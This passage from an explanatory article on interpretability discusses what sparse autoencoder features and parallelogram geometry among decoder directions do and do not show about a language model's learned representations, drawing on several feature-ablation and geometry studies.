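Features can be important even when their effects are inconsistent. When the researchers removed nine TopK features together, the model's accuracy at finding the right label for a set of words fell from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 94% on average.

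A consistent effect on the output is also a demanding standard. A feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects will differ even if its role never changes. The same function vector can likewise lead to "cold" or "small". The study covers one layer of one model, and its strict thresholds partly determine the counts. Still, Hoang and colleagues provide strong evidence that most decoder directions don't push the output the same way in every context. So even if four decoder directions formed a perfect parallelogram, adding the offset between two of them might not change the model's answer in the same way for the other two.

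### What geometry among features is evidence for

A parallelogram among decoder directions is direct evidence only of how one SAE divides up the activations. To attribute it to the model, researchers can reconstruct activations from the relevant features and check whether those also form a parallelogram. If the reconstruction is accurate, the result shouldn't depend on whether the SAE stores "female royal" as one feature or two. For example, the attribute and combination dictionaries give exactly the same vectors for all four words.

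If a pattern passes this test, appears with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and disappears in a version of the model with randomised layers, it is good evidence that the model has learned a regular geometry. Held-out tests are still needed to show that information can be read from the representations, and causal tests to show that the model uses it.

Failing to find parallelograms among single features is much weaker evidence, because the relation may exist only in sums of features. Therefore, the "mostly noise" that Li and colleagues found doesn't show that Gemma lacks regular relations between concepts.

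Features can still help researchers decide where to look. Engels and colleagues found the circle without starting from a list of days, by grouping features and rebuilding the activations from each group. The circle occupies a small part of a space that also contains information about spelling, grammar and much else. Later studies could then find the same circle in the activations without an SAE and test what happens when the model's state moves along it.
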